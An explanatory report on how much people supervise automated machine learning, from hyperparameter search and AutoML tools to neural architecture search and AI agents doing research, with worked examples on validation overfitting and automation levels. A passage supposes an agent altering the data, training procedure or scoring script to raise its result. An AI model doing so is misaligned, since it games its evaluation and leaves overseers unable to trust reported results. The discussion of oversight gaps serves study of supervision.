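# How Much People Supervise Machine Learning Systems That Design Other Models

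## What there is to supervise when software designs a model

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from data rather than from hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, often millions of them, until its answers fit a collection of examples. People still have to decide, among other things, which examples to use, how large the model should be and when the result is good enough. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes some of these choices for them. Since about 2011, such software has taken over tuning settings and then choosing a model's structure. Most recently, AI systems have begun to plan, code and run whole experiments.

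A person who hands a choice to software may still check every result, a few results, or only the final score. She may also keep the authority to stop the work but never have a reason to use it. Any account of supervision therefore needs to report separately whether a person is formally in charge and whether that person looks at the work and understands it.

### Six decisions

If a hospital wants software to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists see the urgent ones first, someone has to make six decisions before the software is used for patients.

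The first thing to supervise is the goal and the score that stands for it. Suppose 5% of the X-rays are urgent and the team scores a model by the share it labels correctly. A model that labels every X-ray "not urgent" then scores 95% and is useless. One remedy is to score models on a set with equal numbers of urgent and ordinary X-rays, where the same model scores only 50%. The score matters more when software searches for designs, because it becomes the evaluator, the test the software uses to rank the designs it tries. A researcher working by hand might notice that a high-scoring model is useless, but the software would still rank it highly.

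The second decision concerns the data: which hospitals the X-rays come from, who labels them, and which ones the team leaves out.

The third thing to supervise is the search space, the set of designs that the automated system may try. The system cannot find a design outside this set, however good that design is. Much of the search space consists of hyperparameters, settings that someone fixes before training, such as the number of layers in the model or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model's numbers). Five hyperparameters with ten permitted values each give 10⁵, or 100,000, possible designs.

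A person or a program must then propose candidates by picking which of the 100,000 designs to train next. A person does this from experience, while software can pick at random, work through a grid, or use the scores so far to predict which designs will score better.

The fifth decision is judging the results. Part of this is arithmetic, ranking the candidates by score. The rest is deciding whether to believe the scores and whether a good score means that the model does what the hospital wanted.

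Last comes release or scaling-up. The hospital puts the model to work, or pays to train a larger version, or drops the project.

Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, divide the same work into five phases: formulating the problem and understanding its context, preparing data, developing the model, deploying it, and monitoring and maintaining it. Model development covers the search space, the proposing of candidates and most of the judging. Those three need separate treatment here because software can take over one while people keep the others, and because academic AutoML research, by their account, has concentrated on this phase. Khuat and colleagues expected problem formulation to be the last phase in which people would be necessary, and thought it unlikely that people would ever give up supervisory oversight.

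### Training, validation and test data

Judging a model fairly requires examples it has not learned from, so teams usually split their data into three parts. The model learns from the training data. The team or the search program compares candidate models on the validation data. The test data go unused until the choice is final, and then the team uses them to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new cases.

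Both a second and a third set are needed because picking the candidate with the highest score tends to inflate that score. Suppose the hospital's search produces 1,000 equally good candidates, each of which would label 90% of new X-rays correctly. On a validation set of 2,000 X-rays, chance typically moves a candidate's score up or down by about 0.7 percentage points (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 2,000). The luckiest of 1,000 independent candidates will land a little over three times that far above the average, at about 92%. That candidate is no better than the rest, so its score on fresh test data will probably fall back to around 90%. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, which usually makes the inflation smaller than in this example, but it tends to grow with the number of candidates tried.

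Test scores also become less reliable when a team reuses the test data. If the team sees a disappointing score, changes the search space and runs the search again, the test set has helped to choose the model and has become a second validation set. So one thing to supervise is who may look at the test data and how often.

### Five forms of supervision

A person can supervise each of the six decisions in five ways. They can set the direction by saying what the work is for, as the hospital does when it chooses its goal. They can approve a particular plan before it runs, such as the list of permitted hyperparameter values. They can watch the work as it happens and step in to correct or halt it. They can review the output afterwards, which may be a score, some code, or the transcript (the full record of what an AI system was told, wrote and did in one session). Finally, they can hold a go/no-go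 decision, which is the power to start, scale up, release or stop something costly or hard to reverse.

The last of these resembles approval in advance but differs in its stakes. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "authorization" for decisions that, if wrong, would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects. Their examples are approving an expensive pre-training run (the long first stage of training a large language model), scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and weakening the oversight of AI agents. An agent here is a language model that acts in steps on a computer, for example by writing code, running it and reading the results.

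How often a person gets involved matters as much as the form their involvement takes. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of ways to evaluate AI assistants, describes a classification in which agents that consult people at each step, or only at the end, rank below agents that never consult anyone. A project may have a human checkpoint, where work stops or can be stopped until a person has looked, after every experiment or only once before release. Either project can be described as having human approval, but checkpoints after every experiment give the supervisor many more chances to learn what is happening, if she uses them. Keeping her attention is a separate problem. Engineers were already studying partial automation as a way to keep operators involved when *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) appeared.

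### One night's search

In the hospital example, a single researcher could do the job alone. In the afternoon she chooses the goal and the score, collects the X-rays, and lists five hyperparameters with ten permitted values each. She picks a standard search program and starts it on 50 processors. Training one candidate takes half an hour, so after ten hours, by morning, the program has trained 1,000 candidates, or 1% of the 100,000 possible combinations. She looks at the top five in the ranked list, runs the winner once on the test data, finds the score satisfactory, and approves the model for use.

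She was in charge by any formal standard. She set the direction, approved the search space in advance, reviewed the outcome, held the go/no-go decision and could have stopped the search at any time. The program only chose which permitted designs to try and sorted them by a score she had chosen. Yet she looked at only five of the 1,000 candidates, and saw little more than a row of settings and a number for each. Reading every candidate's training record for two minutes would have taken her 33 hours.

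Ignoring candidates often does no harm. The 995 that the researcher ignored were failed attempts, and a person tuning the model by hand would have thrown them away too. Khuat and colleagues write that AutoML aims to make human involvement unnecessary but still possible, and the researcher could have opened any record.

A model's score can be misleading in ways that only a closer look would reveal. Suppose emergency department staff place a small metal letter on their X-rays, and emergency patients are more often urgent cases. A candidate model that has learned to detect the letter will score well, even on the test data, because those X-rays come from the same hospital and carry the same letter. It may fail at another hospital. The researcher could have caught this by checking which parts of the image influence the model's answers, or by testing it on X-rays from elsewhere. But she would have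 to decide to run these checks herself, and the ranked list of candidates would give her no reason to.

How much a supervisor ought to see depends on what the software is free to do. A program that can only vary five numbers can do little that she wouldn't expect. An agent that writes its own code might change the data, the training procedure or the scoring script to get a better result, so the record of each attempt may contain changes she would want to know about. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Giving the software more freedom can widen that gap even if the supervisor's habits stay the same, because the process then needs more oversight.

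### Levels of automation

Researchers who want to follow this handover need a way to grade it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed one in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a paper from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The name comes from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US jobs by their tasks. The O\*NET entry closest to a researcher at a leading AI company lists tasks as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Denain, Kwon and Ho instead broke AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category covers running things, which includes monitoring training runs as they happen.

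They rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it. Pistillo and colleagues call the same six steps automation levels AL0 to AL5. The example tasks below come from the hospital case, not from Epoch AI.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | All of the work | Deciding which patients count as urgent |
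| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or wording | Works as before | Polishing the written account of the finished model |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything | Writing the code that loads and resizes the X-rays |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Makes the calls and joins the pieces | Building the training program to a detailed specification |
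| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects course, approves the output | Planning, running and writing up a trial on a second hospital's X-rays |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing | Restarting training runs that crash in the night |

The step from AL3 to AL4 is the important one for supervision. At AL3, a person has to join the pieces of a program together and so must know roughly what each piece does, but at AL4 a person can approve an output without knowing this. One researcher at AL4 may read the agent's code, rerun part of the trial and question its conclusions, while another reads the summary and agrees. Both count as supervision, and the task gets the same rating either way. Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 therefore describes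 who did the work, not how well anyone understood it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accordingly treats the share of research that AI performs and the oversight of AI agents as separate things to measure.

Although the ratings are numerical, Denain, Kwon and Ho assigned them by judgement and call them "quite subjective". They built the list of tasks from a literature review and brainstorming. They acknowledge that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like present human research, and that the list would miss such progress.

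Scales of this kind are much older than AutoML. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Their scale has ten steps. At one, the computer suggests a single course of action, and at the next it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. Higher up, the computer acts and then must inform the person. Above that, it informs her only if she asks, and above that, only if it decides to. These upper steps grade how much the supervisor is told, which Epoch AI's levels do not do directly.

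*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. It rejects another implication of a single ladder, that control must fall as automation rises. The overnight search shows that a system can have both, but also that people can have a lot of power to decide while knowing little about the work.

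Newer scales define their levels differently, so "level 4" means little without the name of its scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines levels by the user's role. At level 5, the highest, the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off switch. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search, defines level 4 as independent planning and execution within objectives people set. It places human approval of consequential decisions at level 3, whereas Epoch AI's AL4 includes human approval of outputs.

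The ratings in *ZGCM-1* also differ sharply between parts of one project. Experimentation and deployment reached level 4, while the design of the model's architecture and learning algorithm sat at level 2 and never went above 3. Even within deployment, the work of putting a model into service is separate from the decision to do so. A single number for a whole project would hide these differences, so the following sections record who made each of the six decisions in each period.

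## Automated tuning and model selection, 2011 to 2017

Proposing candidates was the first of the six decisions that researchers widely automated. Until then, they had mostly picked hyperparameters themselves. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) gives a practical reason for the change. People tune efficiently when they can run only a few trials, but computer clusters and graphics processors had made many more trials possible.

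### Tuning by hand and on a grid

A researcher who tunes by hand trains a model, looks at its score, changes a setting and trains again. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) quote a 2007 description of this routine from a team tuning deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network. The team started with a fairly small network and a few learning rates, checked whether each change raised or lowered the validation error, and used the trend to pick the next values. Then it tried larger networks. For its three-layer networks, the team ran an average of 41 trials per data set, ranging from 13 to 102, and experience from earlier data sets helped with later ones.

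Researchers who tuned models by hand supervised the process as they went, because they had to read the results of earlier trials to choose the next one sensibly. Bergstra and Bengio count the insight researchers gain this way as an advantage of hand tuning, but they call the difficulty other people have in reproducing the results a major drawback.

In grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and a program trains a model with every combination. The method is simple and easy to spread over many computers, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With a limit of 60 trials, the researcher in the hospital example could try only two values for each of her five hyperparameters (2⁵ = 32 combinations), since three values each would take 243 trials.

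### Random search

In random search, the researcher gives a range for each hyperparameter and the program draws every trial's values at random from those ranges. Suppose she counts a setting as good if it belongs to the best 5% of everything the program might draw. One random trial misses the good settings with probability 0.95. Sixty independent trials all miss with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05, so the chance that at least one of them hits is

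1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This holds for any number of hyperparameters. Bergstra and Bengio use the same formula with a stricter target of 1%, which 60 trials would hit only 45% of the time. Getting back to 95% would take about 300 trials.

The formula doesn't guarantee a good result. If she chose the ranges badly, even the best 5% of settings may be poor. And if the program does try a good setting, it will pick it only if that setting scores best on the validation data.

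Random search tends to beat grid search because only a few hyperparameters matter much for any one data set, and researchers rarely know in advance which ones. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, nine random trials test nine values of it, while a three-by-three grid tests only three. Bergstra and Bengio compared the two methods on eight image-classification data sets, tuning seven hyperparameters. Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat grid searches that averaged 100 trials.

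In the 60-trial run, the researcher still decides most of what matters. She picks the score, the data and how to split them, the five hyperparameters, a range for each, and the number of trials. Afterwards she decides whether to believe the winning score and whether to use the model. The program chooses 300 values, five for each trial, and none of these choices requires judgement. But she no longer has to look at results during the run, though she can. Because the trials are independent, she can also stop at any time and still have a complete, smaller experiment.

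Experience still helped on harder problems. Bergstra and Bengio ran 128 random trials on deep belief networks, with up to 32 hyperparameters, and compared the results with the 2007 team's. Random search found a better model on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three, although the team had run about a third as many trials. Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues had also found random search unreliable for these networks. They used programs that chose new trials based on the results of earlier ones, as the team had, and got significantly better results than any previously reported on the most difficult of the 2007 problems.

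### Bayesian optimisation

The best-known family of such programs uses Bayesian optimisation. The program fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untried setting, this model gives a predicted error, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which is usually small near settings the program has already tried and large far from them. The program then works out by how much each untried setting would, on average, beat the lowest error so far, c, counting a failure to beat it as zero. If the predictions follow a bell curve, this expected improvement is

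EI = σ × [u × Φ(u) + φ(u)], where u = (c − μ) ÷ σ.

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u, and Φ(u) is the area under the curve to the left of u. The program trains a model with the setting that has the highest expected improvement, adds the result to its records, refits the statistical model and repeats until its time runs out.

Suppose the hospital's best model so far has an error of 10%, and the program is comparing two settings. Setting A is close to settings the program has tried, with a predicted error of 9.5% and an uncertainty of 0.5 points. Its u is 1, and its expected improvement is 0.5 × (1 × 0.841 + 0.242), or 0.54 points. Setting B is in an unexplored region, with a predicted error of 11% and an uncertainty of 3 points. Its u is −0.333, and its expected improvement is 3 × (−0.333 × 0.369 + 0.377), or 0.76 points.

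The program therefore trains B. A is more likely to beat the current best (an 84% chance, against 37% for B), but B could beat it by much more. If B has an error of 12%, the uncertainty around it shrinks and the program will probably train A next. A supervisor could check this arithmetic to see why the program tried B, but it wouldn't explain why B did badly.

*Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) compared Bayesian optimization with an expert's tuning. The expert, Alex Krizhevsky, had carefully tuned a three-layer network for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and reached a test error of 18%, which matched the best published result. Snoek and colleagues kept the structure of his network and had a program set nine hyperparameters, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the training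 data. The program compared settings on validation images, and its best ones gave an error of 14.98% on the test images. With 10,000 test images, chance typically moves an error rate of that size by less than 0.4 points, so luck with the test images is not a plausible explanation for the three-point gap.

The program's settings also included values the expert might not have tried, such as a learning rate about a hundred times smaller than his. A person approving each proposal in advance might have rejected that value as a mistake, so closer supervision could have made the result worse. The program's task was still narrow, because people had designed the network, picked the nine hyperparameters to tune, and chosen the data and the score.

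### Choosing the algorithm as well

Tuning assumes that someone has already chosen a learning algorithm, such as a decision tree or a neural network. In *Auto-WEKA*, Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012) automated that choice too, using the algorithms in WEKA, a free collection of machine learning programs. They wrote that many users of such packages picked an algorithm by reputation or left its hyperparameters at the default values. This could produce very inaccurate models. On one data set, the best algorithm at its default settings mislabelled 4.93% of the test cases and the worst 99.24%.

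Thornton and colleagues treated the choice of algorithm and the choice of settings as one problem:

(A\*, λ\*) = argmin over A and λ of (1/k) × Σᵢ L(A_λ, trainᵢ, validᵢ), for i = 1 to k.

A is an algorithm and λ is a permitted setting of its hyperparameters. The program splits the training data into k parts for cross-validation, and L is the error on one part after training on the rest. The task is to find the algorithm and settings with the lowest average error over the k parts. The choice of algorithm becomes one more hyperparameter, and many of the others apply only when the program picks the algorithm they belong to.

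Auto-WEKA covered 39 classification algorithms and had 786 hyperparameters. Even with at most ten values for each hyperparameter, there were over 10⁴⁷ possible settings. Most of these came from ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. A single basic algorithm had roughly 10⁸ possible settings, so an ensemble of five had about 10⁴⁰.

*Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* (Feurer, Klein and colleagues, 2015) went further and defined AutoML as producing predictions for a new data set "without human input" and within a fixed computing budget. The user of its system, auto-sklearn, supplied the data, the budget and the measure of error. Some of the system's 110 hyperparameters controlled data preparation (such as filling in missing values or giving rare classes more weight), which had been part of the researcher's second decision.

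Auto-sklearn also used results from earlier searches in place of the experience that the 2007 team carried from one data set to the next. Its developers had run 24-hour searches on 140 data sets and stored the best settings for each. Given new data, the program calculated 38 summary statistics, found the 25 most similar stored data sets and tried their settings first. It then combined models from the search into a weighted ensemble instead of returning the single best model. This improved the predictions, but anyone inspecting the result had more models to understand.

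Auto-sklearn's performance against human experts varied by contest. Feurer, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Auto-sklearn*, report that it won six of the ten phases of the first ChaLearn AutoML challenge, a competition for automated machine learning systems. According to *Automating Data Science* (2021), it significantly outperformed human experts in the track open to them, but experts could still considerably improve the best systems' models by adjusting them by hand. *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019) compared automated systems with human entries on two data sets from Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests. The best human entries clearly beat every automated system on both, and about half of the entries in one contest and two thirds in the other beat auto-sklearn. The people who overtook the best automated system needed 8.57 hours on average to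 refine their first attempt. Two data sets are limited evidence, as the survey acknowledges, but the ChaLearn and Kaggle comparisons both suggest that experts could still improve on automated results.

The developers still kept reducing the user's work. *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020) introduced new ways of running the search. Because these could have made the system harder to set up, it also automated the choice between them.

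### Google's internal tuning service

By 2017 Google had a shared service for this work, called Vizier. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the company's de facto tool for tuning. A user started a study, Vizier's term for one search, by giving it a name and an owner, listing the parameters and their permitted values, and stating whether to maximise or minimise the result. The user also had to supply the program that trained and scored each candidate. Vizier sent out settings and received numbers, without information about what the numbers meant. Golovin and colleagues chose defaults so that most users would never have to think about the search algorithm.

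Users could follow a study on a web dashboard, add their own trials, and deactivate or delete the study at any time. Vizier could also stop individual trials early, a decision that a researcher watching the training curves would once have made. One rule ended a trial if its best result so far was worse than the median of the completed trials' running averages at the same stage. In tests, this rule made the search two to three times as fast as plain random search and almost never ended the trial that would have produced the best result.

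As another safeguard, if a study kept crashing the part of Vizier that proposed settings, the service paused the study and alerted its engineers. This check could catch software faults but not misleading scores.

The studies for one Google research project contained millions of trials in total. A person who spent ten seconds on each result would need about 2,800 hours to read a million of them. Golovin and colleagues open their paper by saying that a complex system acts as a black box once it becomes "easier to experiment with than to understand", which describes the supervisor's position fairly well.

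People did examine every trial in one of the paper's examples, where Vizier tuned a recipe for chocolate chip cookies. The chefs could change a proposed recipe only if they strongly believed they had to, and they noted each change. Google employees tasted and rated the cookies. When the kitchen moved to larger batches, the dough sat longer and the recipes with cayenne pepper came out unexpectedly spicy. The kitchen made these cookies only about twice a week, which was slow enough for people to notice such effects.

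### Overfitting the validation data

The validation score of a search's winning model tends to be too high, by about two percentage points in the hospital's search of 1,000 equally good models. Under the same assumptions, the luckiest of ten models would score about one point too high and the luckiest of a million about three. A small validation set inflates the winning score more than a long search does. With 200 validation X-rays instead of 2,000, the luckiest of 1,000 models would score about six points too high. A person reading the trials one by one would not find the problem, because every score in the log is a correct measurement of that model on those examples.

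In early experiments, Thornton and colleagues found that Auto-WEKA sometimes picked hyperparameters that did very well during the search but poorly on new data. On a data set about credit applicants, the best algorithm at its default settings had a cross-validation error of 22.45%, and one version of Auto-WEKA cut this to 19.59%. On the test data, the default algorithm had an error of 27.33% and Auto-WEKA's choice had an error of 28.33%. That difference is only three of the 300 test cases, so the search may have done no harm, but the gain in cross-validation did not appear on the test data. Across all 21 data sets, Auto-WEKA beat a random search over grids of settings on 20 by cross-validation error and on 15 by test error. It did best on all 11 of the largest data sets, where overfitting is less of a risk.

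Auto-WEKA also had a built-in warning. It withheld 30% of the training data from the search, then checked whether the settings that had looked better and better during the search also did better on the withheld data. For the credit data, the correlation was only 0.20. Thornton and colleagues called this a weak signal and cautioned that even a high correlation does not guarantee a small gap between validation and test results.

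The stronger check, which they used for their own results, is a test set used only once. It depends on the people who hold the data keeping to that rule. Suppose the hospital runs 20 separate searches and keeps the model with the best test score. Even if all 20 models are equally good, that score will be more than one point too high on 2,000 test X-rays. The search program cannot prevent this, because the team chooses the model outside the program. The same problem can develop more slowly on public benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, because researchers test on the same images year after year and build on the designs that scored well.

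A test score can be misleading even when nobody has touched the test set. Feurer and colleagues' definition of AutoML assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data. This is true in the hospital example, so the test score did not reveal the problem with the metal letter.

### Who held each decision

These results describe an earlier practice, because they come from models that a team could train hundreds of times. Developers of the largest language models in 2025 and 2026 cannot repeat full-size training that often, so they typically tune much smaller models and use the trends to choose settings for one very expensive run. AI agents now plan and carry out some of those smaller experiments.

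| Decision | Tuning by hand | Random search and Bayesian optimisation | Auto-WEKA and auto-sklearn | Vizier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and score | Researcher | Researcher | Auto-WEKA's developers; auto-sklearn's user | User |
| Data | Researcher | Researcher | User, with software doing some of the preparation | User |
| Search space | Researcher | Researcher | The tool's developers | User |
| Proposing candidates | Researcher | Software | Software | Software, unless the user adds trials |
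| Judging results | Researcher, after every trial | Software ranks; researcher decides whether to believe the winner | Software ranks; user decides whether to believe the result | Software ranks and can end weak trials; user decides whether to believe the winner |
| Release or scaling-up | People | People | People | People |

With Auto-WEKA and auto-sklearn, the tool's developers chose the search space instead of the user, though they had never seen the user's data. Both teams wanted to serve users without expertise in machine learning. These users were free to reject the winning model, but often lacked the knowledge to see why they should.

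## Searching for architectures and learning algorithms, 2016 to 2023

Auto-WEKA and auto-sklearn chose among learning algorithms that people had already written. From 2016, researchers increasingly used software to design the models themselves. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which applies an operation. Its architecture is its set of layers, operations and connections, and neural architecture search is automated search over those choices. Fewer projects later searched for parts of the learning procedure, such as the rule that updates a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

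### A network that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller writes an architecture as a list of choices. For each layer, it chooses the height and width of the filters (small windows that slide across the image), the number of filters, and which earlier layers feed into this one. Height and width can each be 1, 3, 5 or 7, and a layer can have 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. The controller assigns each option a probability and draws one at random according to those probabilities.

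Another program builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. It then measures accuracy on 5,000 validation images. The reward, R, is the cube of the highest validation accuracy from the last five passes. Cubing widens the differences between good networks' rewards, so accuracies of 90% and 95% give rewards of 0.73 and 0.86.

The controller learns from these rewards by reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they came before a high reward. After each batch of m architectures, a training step moves the controller's own weights, θ, in the direction

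(1/m) × Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ) × (Rₖ − b).

Here aₜ is the t-th choice in architecture k, P(aₜ) is the probability the controller gave that choice, and ∇ is the direction to move θ to raise that probability. The baseline b is a moving average of earlier results. If b is 0.73, the update makes every choice in a network that scores 0.86 more likely, and every choice in one that scores 0.60 less likely. A poor layer in a good network therefore gets the same credit as the other layers, and the controller needs many examples to distinguish good layers from poor ones.

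Zoph and Le trained 800 networks at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs), and the controller tried 12,800 architectures. *Neural Architecture Search*, a 2023 survey of the field, reports that the work took two weeks and credits it with starting the modern wave of research on the subject.

The first search produced a 15-layer network with a test error of 5.50%. Zoph and Le then changed the search space. They allowed two pooling layers, which shrink the image, at layers 13 and 24. They also had the controller design blocks of three layers instead of single layers and choose from smaller numbers of filters. The best network from the new search had 39 layers and an error of 4.47%. Finally, they added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The best hand-designed network of a similar kind had an error of 3.74%, and one that also used a technique for saving parameters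 reached 3.46%. The automated design therefore became competitive with the best hand-designed networks only after people had changed the search space and enlarged the resulting network.

They also tested altered versions of the 15-layer design. Connecting every layer to every other raised the error slightly, to 5.56%, while removing all the connections that skip layers raised it to 7.97%. A supervisor can use experiments like these to learn which parts of a design matter, which the design's score alone doesn't show.

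### Making the search cheaper

Few research groups had 800 GPUs, so much of the work that followed tried to reduce the computation needed. One way was to search for parts of a network instead of a whole one. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), which introduced the NASNet networks, had the controller design two small modules, or cells. People then stacked copies of the cells to make a full network, and could search with a small stack and build a large one afterwards. The search spaces in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) contained about 1.6 × 10²⁹ possible whole networks but only 1.3 × 10¹¹ networks made from cells. The NASNet search still used 450 GPUs for three to four days.

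AmoebaNet replaced the controller with regularised evolution, which keeps a population of designs. In each cycle the program draws a few at random, copies the best of them, makes one random change to the copy, trains and scores it, and adds it to the population. It then discards the oldest design, so one with a lucky score cannot stay forever. The search still took a lot of computation. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) lists 3,150 GPU-days for AmoebaNet and 2,000 for NASNet.

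Sharing weights among candidates brought the big reduction in computing. Pham and colleagues noticed that earlier searches trained each candidate fully, measured its accuracy and then threw its weights away. Their system, ENAS, keeps one large network that contains every candidate as a subnetwork. It alternates between training the shared weights, using candidates that the controller draws, and training the controller on the candidates' validation scores. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU, used over 1,000 times less computing than NASNet's search, and found a network with an error of 2.89%.

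Weight sharing made the scores less trustworthy, however, because each candidate runs on weights that were also changed by training other candidates. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that sharing prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance, and that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge.

Liu and colleagues removed the separate candidates altogether. Choosing one operation from a menu is an all-or-nothing decision, so a program can't improve the choice by small steps. Their method, DARTS, puts a weighted mixture of all the operations at every connection in the cell:

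ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) ÷ Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] × o(x).

Here x is the input, o is one of the permitted operations and αₒ is an adjustable number that sets its share of the mixture. If three operations have α values of 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Because a small change in α produces a small change in the output, the program can adjust α by gradient descent, the same step-by-step method that trains the weights.

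The search has two nested goals. The program looks for the α that minimises the validation error, given the weights w that minimise the training error for that α:

minimise L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) = argmin over w of L_train(w, α).

Training the weights fully after each change in α would take too long, so DARTS approximates the result with one training step. At the end of the search, it keeps the operations with the largest shares and trains the resulting network from scratch. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times, briefly trained the four resulting networks, and picked the one that did best on validation data. The searches took four GPU-days and the selection took one, and the final network had an average error of 2.76%.

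Each of these savings left a supervisor with less to inspect. The 2016 search recorded the accuracy of each of the 12,800 networks it trained. A DARTS search produces only one large mixture and its α values, with no record of how any alternative design would have performed alone.

### Comparisons with random designs

By 2019 there were dozens of search methods, each with good results on the same few benchmarks. Few researchers had checked how well a design picked at random would do. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, noted that the ENAS comparison used one random architecture and the DARTS comparison on CIFAR-10 used 24. They also found that none of the 12 papers they examined, all of which had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018, provided everything another team would need to reproduce its results exactly.

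Li and Talwalkar tested two kinds of random search on the DARTS search space. The first, which uses early stopping, trains many random designs for one pass through the data, keeps the best quarter, trains those four times as long, and repeats this up to 300 passes. It evaluated more than 700 designs in nine GPU-days. The second shares weights as ENAS does, but has no controller. It picks a random design at each training step. After training, it uses the shared weights to score thousands of random designs and keeps the best.

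| Method | How it picks designs | Search cost (GPU-days) | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | Trained controller | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| ENAS | Trained controller, shared weights | 0.5 for one run | 2.89% (best result) |
| DARTS, as published | Gradient descent | 5 | 2.76% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | Gradient descent | 10 | 2.78% |
| Random search with early stopping | At random | 9 | 3.03% |
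| Random search with shared weights | At random | 9.7 | 2.85% |

Of the 10,000 test images, DARTS classified about 25 more correctly than random search with early stopping and about seven more than random search with shared weights. NASNet and AmoebaNet did better than DARTS and both random searches, but used a different search space and at least 200 times as much computing.

Random search results also varied between runs. Five more runs of the shared-weights version gave errors between 2.86% and 3.00%. On Penn Treebank, a language benchmark, one run beat DARTS and another, with different random seeds, did worse. Li and Talwalkar also write that they used test-set scores to choose among the random CIFAR-10 designs, so the 2.85% error may be slightly too low. Their results still support the modest conclusion that the gap between specialised methods and random search was much smaller than the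 earlier comparisons had suggested.

They also found a weakness in how people chose the final design. When they reran DARTS four times, the design that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600. The original DARTS experiments had made the choice after 100 passes.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, ran a wider test, with eight methods on five image data sets. For each method and data set they ran eight searches, and also drew eight designs at random from the method's own search space. They trained all 16 networks in the same way and calculated

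RI = 100 × (accuracy of searched designs − accuracy of random designs) ÷ accuracy of random designs.

This measures the effect of the search alone, because the searched and random designs use the same search space and training. The baseline is the average random design, which is easier to beat than random search, since random search keeps the best of many designs. Even so, the search methods did worse than the baseline in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The largest gain was 2.87%, and only one method, PDARTS, beat the baseline on all five data sets.

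To find out where the high accuracies were coming from, they then took eight random designs from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with increasingly sophisticated recipes, adding longer training, wider layers and distortions of the training images. The best recipe beat the plainest by over three percentage points, while the best gain from searching on the same data set was 0.69 points. One of the random designs, trained with the best recipe, reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result at the time.

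The search space accounted for much of the remaining performance. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Their accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. Replacing the set of operations with a deliberately poor one lowered accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, so the hand-designed arrangement of cells probably mattered more than the operations the search chose from. When they trained 32 designs twice with different random seeds, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs of designs swapped order.

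People had made most of the important design choices before the search began. They had fixed how the cells fit together, listed operations they knew worked, and developed the training recipe. Such a narrow search space acts as strong advance approval, since almost nothing the software can pick will be bad, but it also leaves the software little to contribute.

The published accuracies were mostly sound, but human review failed because researchers and reviewers credited them to the search methods without testing that explanation. They could have tested it by training eight random designs, which would have taken about 12 GPU-days at the 1.5 GPU-days that Liu and colleagues give for fully training one network.

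The criticism has limits. Yang and colleagues included only methods that could search in under four GPU-days, and most of the eight were variants of DARTS. Zoph and Le found in the original 2016 work that their controller clearly beat random search on a different space of about 6 × 10¹⁶ language-model designs.

### Shared benchmarks and larger spaces
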